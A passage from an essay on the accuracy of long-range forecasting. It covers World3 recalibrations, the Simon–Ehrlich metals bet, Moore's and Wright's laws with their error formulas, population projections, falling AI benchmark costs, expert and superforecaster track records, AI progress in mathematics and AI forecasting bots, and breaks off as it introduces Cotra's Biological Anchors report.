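In 2008 the physicist Graham Turner compared three of the book's scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four scenarios with newer data and found that two fitted best. In one, resources are twice as large as in the standard run and pollution causes a collapse. In the other, technology improves quickly, and growth gives way to a decline but not a collapse. The scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst, but Herrington notes that the differences in fit were rarely large.

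*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, 2023) adjusted World3's parameters to fit the data better. The new run still overshoots and collapses, but most quantities peak higher and a few years later than before. The lifetime of industrial capital was among the parameters that changed most.

These comparisons show that World3 matched several decades of growth reasonably well, which is more than many of its early critics expected. They cannot show whether a collapse will follow, because the scenarios all rise at similar rates before the turning point and data from that period can hardly distinguish them. The 1960 population equation was only 12 percent too high in 2000, even though it reaches infinity just 27 years later. Recalibrating World3 can't help much either, because a model adjusted to fit recent data has not predicted those data. A better test would be a hindcast, which means fitting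 the model to data up to 1990 and then checking whether it predicts the next thirty years better than a simple trend does.

Herrington's result counts against the original standard run, in which resources ran short early. Doubling the resources improved the fit, so the first estimate was probably too low. World3 may also be missing a variable if steady technical progress continues. The scenarios should diverge over the next ten or twenty years, which will make the data much more informative.

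### The bet on five metals

Ehrlich warned in 1968 that famine would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s and 1980s. Dahl (2005), in *Population Equation*, says that Ehrlich, like Malthus, underestimated how resourceful people would be in feeding themselves. Julian Simon expected the same resourcefulness to make raw materials cheaper. He thought the high prices caused by a shortage would encourage people to find new supplies and substitutes, which would eventually leave the material cheaper than before.

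In 1980 Simon invited his opponents to choose any raw materials and bet on their prices. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and made an imaginary purchase of $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if they cost less.

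World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, and all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Their combined value fell by about 58 percent, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Substitution contributed to the fall in prices. For example, aluminium and plastic replaced some tin packaging, and telephone companies began using glass fibre instead of copper wire. But other causes had little to do with either man's theory. The bet began when prices were high after the inflation of the 1970s, and a deep recession followed. The price of tin also fell sharply after 1985, when an international agreement that had supported it ran out of money.

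Simon would often have lost in other decades. The historian Paul Sabin reports in *The Bet* (2013) that economists replayed the wager for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won about six times out of ten. This is weak evidence for Ehrlich, because most of those periods overlap and the data contain only about ten separate decades. Six wins in ten would be unsurprising if each bet were a coin toss.

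A ten-year bet is too short to measure a slow trend in such volatile prices. Suppose that real metal prices fall by 1 percent a year on average, as Simon would expect, but that other influences typically move them by about 40 percent in either direction over a decade. Simon would then win only about 60 percent of ten-year bets. If those influences accumulated at random, he would win almost 80 percent of hundred-year bets.

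In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide and less cropland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Both sides could have been right about the trends they chose, since temperatures and life expectancy have both risen.

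### Had critics named the cause?

In each case, someone had identified the weak assumption beforehand or soon afterwards. In 1945 the demographer Frank Notestein had described how birth rates fall as countries industrialise, and Europe's had already fallen a long way. In 1958 the United Nations projected births and deaths separately and arrived at about 6.3 billion people for 2000, much closer to the actual population than the equation's 6.9 billion. Demographers also doubted simple links between population and environmental damage. *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* quotes Ansley Coale's remark in 1968 that even half the American population could ruin its water and air by discharging waste without restriction. The damage depended on the amount of waste per person, which governments could regulate, as well as the number of people.

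The Sussex group and Nordhaus pointed to technical progress and prices within about a year of *The Limits to Growth*, and Simon explained before the bet why metals might become cheaper. None of them had to foresee a radically new discovery, because smaller families, recycling and substitute materials were already familiar. The models' failures therefore give only limited support to the view that long-range forecasts fail because nobody can list what is coming. They are better evidence that people respond to crowding, prices and new opportunities in ways that change the relationships in a model.

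Critics could name the response but did not know how strong it would be. Notestein's account gave no date for the fall in births in India or Brazil, and the Sussex group could show how much technical progress would prevent a collapse, but not whether that progress would continue. Simon's theory gave no dates either. He would have lost the same bet between 2000 and 2010, when the five metals became more expensive as China's industry expanded.

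## Which forecasts from a few variables have held for decades?

Metal prices rise and fall without a steady trend, but many manufactured goods have become cheaper at a fairly regular rate for decades. Forecasters extend such trends with two simple rules, and researchers have tested both on dozens of technologies. These tests and the record of the United Nations' population projections are the best evidence that a forecast from a few variables can work.

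### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 the American engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. Ten years later he changed this to every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time:

*p*ₜ = *p*₀e^(*μt*).

Here *p*₀ is the cost today, *p*ₜ is the cost after *t* years, and *μ* is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost. For solar panels *μ* has been about −0.10, so the cost has fallen by about 9.5 percent a year and halved about every seven years.

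Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, related cost to experience instead of time in 1936. If *x* is the number of units ever made and *a* is the cost of the first one, Wright's law is

*p* = *ax*^(−*w*).

Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*), so with *w* = 0.32 the product gets 20 percent cheaper each time. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design. Others later applied his rule to whole industries whose designs kept changing.

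A government deciding whether to subsidise solar power would like to know whether Moore's law or Wright's law is true. Moore's law says panels get cheaper over time whatever anyone does, while Wright's law says building more of them makes them cheaper sooner. Past data rarely show which is right, because output usually grows exponentially while prices fall exponentially. If panels get 9.5 percent cheaper every year and cumulative output doubles every three years, they also get 26 percent cheaper with every doubling, so both laws fit equally well.

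### The hindcasts

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For every possible starting year, they fitted each law to the earlier data only, forecast all the later years, and compared the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs.

In Nagy and colleagues' comparison, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A law based on annual output did worse over short horizons, and one that combined annual with cumulative output did worse over long ones, probably because it had an extra parameter to estimate. Nordhaus's formula, which combined Moore's law with Wright's, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison. Adding a variable made these forecasts worse, which gives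 some support to using only one.

A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law's cost forecast was too high, the other's usually was too.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked whether a forecaster can know in advance how wrong a forecast is likely to be. They collected 66 cost series and kept the 53 that showed clear improvement. They then made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each based on only the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon almost as their formula predicted.

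### Why the error grows

The formula comes from a simple random walk model. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by *μ* plus an independent random shock with standard deviation *K*. The shocks do not fade, because next year's cost starts from this year's. Since the shocks are independent, their variances add, giving a total variance of *K*²*τ* after *τ* years.

The forecaster also has to estimate *μ*, by averaging the last *m* yearly changes. That average has a variance of *K*²/*m*. A mistake in the yearly rate repeats every year, so after *τ* years it is *τ* times as large and its variance is *τ*² times as large. Adding the two parts gives the variance of the error in log cost:

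*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The two parts of the forecast error are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the historical record. Over longer horizons, most of the error comes from a wrong estimate of the rate.

If *K* = 0.15, which is about right for solar panels, and *m* = 20, the variance at ten years is 0.0225 × 15 = 0.34. Its square root is 0.58, and e^0.58 is about 1.8, so about two-thirds of actual costs would be within a factor of 1.8 of the forecast. At thirty years the factor is 3.7.

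These figures are too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond found that squared errors were about twice as large as the plain formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. They corrected for this with one extra number, 0.63, chosen to match the errors they had observed. The table applies the formula with and without this correction to a technology whose costs fall at solar's rate.

| Horizon | Expected fall in cost | Typical error, plain formula | Typical error, with runs of good and bad years |
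|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.7-fold | factor of 1.8 | factor of 2.2 |
| 20 years | 7.4-fold | factor of 2.6 | factor of 3.6 |
| 30 years | 20-fold | factor of 3.7 | factor of 5.8 |

Both versions also leave out a smaller correction for having to estimate *K* as well as *μ*. This correction multiplies the variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), an increase of 12 percent with twenty years of data.

The expected fall in cost grows faster over time than the forecast error, so a forecaster looking further ahead can be surer that the cost will fall, even while being less sure what it will be. In the last column's model, the chance that the technology costs more than it does today drops from about 10 percent at ten years to between 4 and 5 percent at thirty.

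This holds only if the underlying rate stays constant, which the formula assumes. The hindcasts include some technologies whose trends broke, but the breaks were not frequent or large enough to ruin the results. However, most series are only fifteen or twenty years long, and many of the chemical ones come from a book published in 1972. A thirty-year error figure is therefore extrapolated from tests that covered no more than twenty years.

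### Solar power, experts and models

Nuclear and solar power both reached practical use in the 1950s. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive over its history, while coal cost about the same as in 1890 after adjusting for inflation. Farmer and Lafond expected solar panel prices to keep falling by roughly 10 percent a year, to about 15 cents a watt in 2030, and gave a 5 percent chance that panels would be no cheaper by then. Chinese manufacturers were already charging less than 15 cents a watt in 2024, partly because they had built more factory capacity than they could use.

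Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. The International Renewable Energy Agency later put the 2020 average for large solar plants at 5.7 cents. Nagy and colleagues estimated that large plants cost about two thirds as much as household systems, which would put households at 8 or 9 cents, above the central forecast but within its range. Panel prices have fallen faster than the cost of the wiring, frames and labour needed to install them.

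Most energy models did much worse. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) note that the models used to plan energy policy have mostly overestimated the cost of renewable power and underestimated how much of it people would build. For 2010 to 2020, the projections they collected had the cost of solar systems falling by an average of 2.6 percent a year, and none exceeded 6 percent. The cost actually fell by 15 percent a year, so by 2020 the average projection was almost four times too high. Extending a 10 percent annual decline would have given a figure too high by a factor of 1.8, which is the typical ten-year error in the plain formula.

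Individual experts have made similar mistakes. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' past cost estimates for six energy technologies with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws, using actual costs in 2019 as the test. The two laws' forecasts were closer on average, and their ranges contained the actual cost more often. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts surveyed in 2020 expected wind power costs in 2050 to be half what experts had predicted five years earlier. Experts have also been too optimistic about some technologies. For several decades, their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

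Meng and colleagues also found that every method, including the two laws, underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. They think this was probably because policies and markets changed the whole energy sector at once. If so, the trend forecasts were missing a variable, and their errors for different technologies went in the same direction instead of cancelling out. The sum of trend forecasts for solar, wind and batteries is therefore unlikely to be much more reliable than the individual forecasts.

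### Counting people

Population projections have an even better record, at least for the world as a whole. Bulatao (2001) reports that eleven world forecasts made since 1957 missed the population in 2000 by an average of 2.6 percent. All but one came within 4 percent, much closer than the 1960 population equation. In the longest test in the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a projection made about forty years earlier was off by 4 percent, which is about 250 million people, or 8 percent of the growth over that period. According to Population Matters' *Reproductive Rights and Global Population Projections*, the United Nations projected in 1968 that the population in 1990 would be 5.44 billion, and the actual population was about 5.3 billion.

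Most people who will be alive in thirty years have already been born, which gives demographers a great advantage over people who forecast technology. The National Academies volume cites this as one reason for the small errors, along with demographers' skill at predicting broad trends in births and deaths. It also notes that overestimates for some countries partly cancel underestimates for others.

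The record is a little weaker than it looks. The eleven forecasts all aimed at the same year, so they amount to far fewer than eleven independent tests, and the later ones had short horizons. Our World in Data notes that projections from the 1950s were often more than 10 percent out. Forecasts for single countries are much less reliable than those for the world total. Keilman (1998) concluded that older forecasts for industrialised countries had been useful for perhaps ten to fifteen years ahead. He added that more sophisticated methods had done little to improve accuracy in the few countries where researchers had looked closely.

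Population forecasts also lose this advantage over longer periods. The United Nations now expects the world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Most of those people have not been born, and neither have many of their parents, so the figure depends mainly on how many children future couples will want.

### The price of an AI test score

The newest trend of this kind is also the fastest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) track the lowest cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on an exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents. By their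 comparison, the price of computing power has fallen a sixth as fast and the price of DNA sequencing a quarter as fast.

However, the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that this is because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Extending the trend for ten years requires choosing a rate, and a forecast at thirteenfold a year ends up about 26,000 times lower than one at 4.7-fold. The detailed data also cover only about three years, so in the random-walk model, uncertainty about the rate would outweigh all other sources of uncertainty after three more.

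Other researchers get different numbers. Epoch AI, which published Roodman and Bye's work, had earlier estimated a fall of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score chosen. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found a five- to tenfold fall each year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index like the ones statisticians use for computers. The index fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, compared with 92 percent for a thirteenfold fall, and did not fall in the first half of 2026.

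These results are compatible because they measure different prices. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu tracks the list prices of all models on sale, adjusted for capability. Someone who needs one routine task done can get the larger saving by switching to the cheapest model, but a company that always buys the best model may save nothing. Zhu also found no clear fall in the adjusted price of a completed task, though the data covered too few of the cheapest models to test Roodman's thirteenfold figure.

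### Why some trends last

*Technology Review*, MIT's magazine, publishes lists of coming breakthroughs. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) found that these forecasts had done poorly and suggested watching rates of improvement instead. The advice fits Popper's argument, since a cost trend can continue whichever breakthrough comes next. Solar panels became cheaper through thinner slices of silicon, better cells, bigger factories and many other changes. If one idea had failed, others could have made up much of the difference. In AI, better chips, algorithms and training data can all lower the cost of reaching a given benchmark score.

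Such a trend also has to be measured in a unit that stays the same over time, as a kilowatt-hour or a person does. Televisions have changed, and Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that some of their series don't separate goods becoming cheaper from goods becoming better. AI benchmarks are even less stable, because their questions can leak into training data. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of such leaks, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the measured gain in capability fell by about half under two of the three statistical methods.

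Expectations also help keep a trend going. From the 1990s, chip makers published shared roadmaps of what each supplier had to achieve, and by when, to stay on Moore's law. A company that planned for slower progress risked falling behind its rivals. Moore's forecast was therefore partly a target, like the forecasts that come true because investors believe them. This made it more reliable while the industry could afford the research, but it may not hold after that.

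Coal made no similar progress because miners had to dig deeper, much as Jevons had warned, and this roughly cancelled the gains from their improving methods.

### Trends that nobody kept

Moore's law is a success picked out in hindsight. Farmer and Lafond also relied on hindsight when they dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because the full series showed no clear fall in cost. A forecaster at the start could not have seen that data. They report that changing the selection made little difference to the basic results. But the database probably makes the method look more accurate than it is even before anyone removes a series, because nobody compiles decades of costs for products that fail early. Nagy and colleagues, for example, accepted only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of data.

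One trend can also stop while another that looked equally reliable continues. Until about 2004, processors' clock speeds rose along with the number of transistors on a chip. Then speeds levelled off because faster chips ran too hot, while the number of transistors kept growing. Someone in 2000 who chose clock speed as the key variable would have forecast badly despite having decades of good data. An engineer might have foreseen the heat problem, but not from the trend alone.

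Even a correct cost forecast leaves out most of what people want to know. In 1975 someone could have extended Moore's law for thirty years and got the price of a transistor roughly right. But that forecast would not have included search engines, online shopping or the decline of newspapers, so it could not have helped a newspaper owner decide whether to buy a new printing press.

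## How accurate are people who forecast years ahead?

The newspaper owner of 1975 could also have asked an expert. Experts don't have to list their variables or state how they combine them, so they can consider things that no model includes. It is surprisingly hard to find out whether this makes their long-range forecasts more accurate.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence of how accurate long-range forecasts are for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know how much to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He found mostly anecdotes, with believers in long-range forecasting listing predictions that came true and skeptics listing famous failures.

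Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but did not specify how accurate they would be. Another predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled that prediction, but the decade depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the two sources that could settle it give different figures, and one covers only people aged 15 and over.

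A few of the forecasts that can be checked did well. In 1980 forecasters expected 6.35 billion people in 2000, which was about 3 percent too high. A 1972 forecast predicted 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. Both forecasts extended the trend of a single, steadily rising quantity.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and words express confidence less clearly than numbers do. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance". The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against.

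A correct forecast proves little if it was easy to make, and most old studies include no simple rule or poll of non-experts to compare the forecasts with. Few forecasters expected anyone to check their work, so they had little incentive to be accurate. When one method did better than another, the studies could seldom show why. Muehlhauser also doubted that the questions in old studies resembled those his employer had to answer.

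He commissioned a new study of several hundred long-range forecasts, but its scoring was flawed. The analysts treated each forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1978, for example, somebody predicted that 55.2 percent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 percent, so the forecast was nearly right. The analysts marked it wrong because the share had already reached 55 percent in 1985.

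### A hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade each one from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). About 45 of the hundred averaged 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate. The experts gave some of their best marks to satellite broadcasts received at home and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

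Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their main list of innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the innovations to arrive. He notes that they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1 (17 to 83 percent), so everything on the main list should have had a probability above 83 percent. On that reading, they were hugely overconfident.

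About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, but no more than half were in any of the other eight fields. Albright asked whether Moore's law had made computing more predictable. The economist John Kay points out in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone projecting past rates of change in 1966 would have expected far more progress in materials, transport and drugs than happened, and too little only in electronics. A forecast that something will exist by 2000 comes true whether progress is as fast as the forecaster expected or much faster. Kahn and Wiener may therefore have scored well in computing because it advanced so quickly, without having judged its speed correctly.

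Albright's method also could not penalise them for omissions, such as an innovation that transformed the economy but was not among the hundred.

### Tetlock's experts

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing the questions and the possible answers in advance. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked 284 experts for probabilities on questions such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. They answered questions inside and outside their own fields.

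Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat a rule that simply extended past frequencies, at least for changes of leader, government policies and economic indicators. The study did not show that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though many readers concluded this.

In Tetlock's study, experts had little accuracy even one or two years ahead, and they did only slightly worse on longer forecasts, mostly of three to five years. According to scores Muehlhauser looked up, the gap between the experts' probabilities and the actual frequencies was about 15 percentage points for the shorter forecasts and about 16 for the longer ones. The share of the variation in outcomes that the experts could predict fell from about 16 percent to 13 percent. Tetlock himself later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance" by five years, but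 the study did not show that it collapses after that point.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

Tetlock also asked a few people some 25-year questions, and by 2022 he could score the answers. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions, along with 40 questions about whether particular borders would change. Four people in the 1988 group and eleven in the 1997 group specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine in the 1997 group specialized in border disputes. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

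The table gives their average Brier scores. A Brier score is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Someone who gives 90 percent to an event that never happens scores 0.81. The "no change" rule always gives a probability of zero. The "base rate" rule always gives the frequency at which such events turned out to happen, which nobody could have known at the time.

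| Question and horizon | No change | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

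Both groups beat the two rules at 10 and 25 years. Specialists were clearly better than generalists on nuclear weapons, but no better on borders. The specialists gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9 percent to the others. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up paper, compares the forecasts for pairs of countries, one that went nuclear and one that did not. The specialists had given the first a higher probability about 97 percent of the time, and the generalists 89 percent.

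These results rest on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status, and India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. They concede that the questions were easy and the period was calm, though the specialists still did better when only the harder cases were counted.

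The calm period also helped the specialists' score on a question about nuclear weapons. In 1997 they gave an average chance of 5 percent that somebody would use one in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13 percent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but one decade is too little evidence to tell which figure was closer to the true risk.

Tetlock and colleagues suspect that a simple model could reproduce the specialists' forecasts. Its inputs would be whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is threatened, whether alliances could reassure it, and whether sanctions, strikes or aid could make it give up the programme. An expert who reasons this way is making a key-variable forecast without writing it down, and contributes by knowing which variables matter. This may also explain the results for borders, since political scientists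 know much less about what causes borders to change than engineers know about how to build a bomb.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some were experts in these subjects. Others were "superforecasters", who had placed near the top of Tetlock's later forecasting contests, where most questions closed within six months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. The experts remained more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI over the long run.

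By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. The biggest surprise came at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, where AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to this result and to the scores AI reached on three benchmarks.

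| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These four outcomes were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because faster progress in language models raised all four. If they had been independent, the probability of all four occurring would have been one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 by the experts'. If the other three always occurred whenever the least likely one did, it would have been 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts.

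The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not cautious about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but they were less accurate on both of these questions.

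Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. On average, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

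### Mathematics in 2026

Progress in mathematics soon went beyond the Olympiad gold. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top hundred as resolved within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal AI models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

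The simple rules that beat most forecasters in the 2022 tournament would have failed badly here. Mathematicians had solved at most 31 of the problems in 34 years, so a base-rate forecast for those six months would have been about half a problem. Even a forecast that assumed every year would match the best year on record would have been only two. The count of past solutions was accurate, but it left out a new kind of problem-solver.

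People who followed AI closely did better, though few of them gave numbers. In December 2025, AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* said it was a matter of time before all of mathematics fell to AI, though progress might hit a wall first. Early in 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announced a new benchmark of unsolved problems and said AI seemed likely to soon solve problems that no human had solved. Both had the direction right, but AI systems had already solved a few minor open problems by then, and "soon" and "a matter of time" can't be scored, for the reasons Muehlhauser gave.

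Others expected slower or patchier progress. In an interview titled *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt took Olympiad gold as a good guide to what models could do at the time. His view may still be right, because a system can solve famous problems and remain weak at other parts of mathematics. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, hoped that modern methods would solve the obscure ones. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he thought this would leave a core of hard problems to "demonstrate the limits of our knowledge".

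### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now also compete with the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. But four of the professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the best ten.

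In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Cowen was much closer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) withdrew the view he had held a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

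Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extend lines on graphs had long predicted that AI would overtake the best forecasters in 2026 or 2027. But the prediction depended on which graph they extended. In Wilson's series, the bots were 11.3 points behind in the third quarter of 2024, then 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points behind over the next three quarters. Someone who extended that line in mid-2025 would have expected the gap to widen, but by spring 2026 it was only 1.25 points.

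A good record over months is weak evidence of accuracy over decades, for people or for machines. Suppose an event has a 3 percent chance of happening each year, independently of other years, and a forecaster believes the chance is 1 percent. In a one-year contest, the mistake adds (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004, to the forecaster's expected Brier score, which is far too little to notice among a few hundred questions. Over 25 years, the true chance is 1 − 0.97^25, or 53 percent, but the forecaster's belief implies 22 percent. That mistake adds about 0.10 to the expected score, which is more than either group's whole score on the 25-year nuclear weapons questions in Tetlock's study.

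Long-range questions also depend on changes that are unlikely to happen within a few months, such as the arrival of an unlisted technology. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the questions settled so far and their estimates of the risks up to 2100, so the short-run scores could not show whose long-run estimates to trust. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a forum post about a tournament of this kind, suggests that the tournament's long-range answers were closer to an opinion poll than to forecasts.

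Nobody has been able to score an AI system on a real 25-year forecast. Researchers could avoid the wait with a hindcast, which tests a model on a past period, but today's models were trained on texts about what happened after 2000, so researchers would have to train one only on older texts. It is also unclear how much better forecasts can get. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes two possibilities. Either the best human forecasters are already near the limit of what can be predicted, and AI will level off slightly above them, or AI will go far beyond them. The next few years should settle this for short-range questions.

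### Which way the errors go

Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated its performance on the Olympiad and all three benchmarks, and the superforecasters did so by more each time. Silver and de Neufville also underestimated how well AI would forecast. All these cases involve tasks with checkable answers, and most come from the same burst of progress in language models.

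Earlier forecasters erred in the opposite direction, expecting AI to advance faster than it did. One of the forecasts Muehlhauser collected, from 1964, was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Forecasters have therefore erred in the same direction for a few years, but not over the history of the field.

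The tournament's next large group of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. Anyone who raises those figures because of the recent errors assumes that forecasters are still too cautious, which is reasonable for 2030 but much riskier for 2060.

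## Can the arrival of human-level AI be dated from computing power, money and algorithms?

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament could give a probability for human-level AI without showing how they reached it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had published a forecast in 2020 with every step written out. Her report, usually called Biological Anchors, was for several years the forecast that others in the field started from or argued against.

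Cotra forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive. In the 2021 AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined this as software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which she took to mean making the economy grow ten times as fast. People have also used her date for "human-level AI", although that term describes ability rather than economic effect.

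She asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train such a system. Her answer depends on four variables: the computation needed to train it with 2020 methods, the rate of algorithmic progress, the price of computation, and how much developers will spend on one training run.

### Six guesses at one number

Nobody had trained such a system, so nobody could measure the first variable. Cotra estimated it from the human brain, which shows that some amount of computation is enough. There are several ways to count the computation that produced a brain, and a 2022 Epoch AI guide to her report describes the six "anchors" she used.

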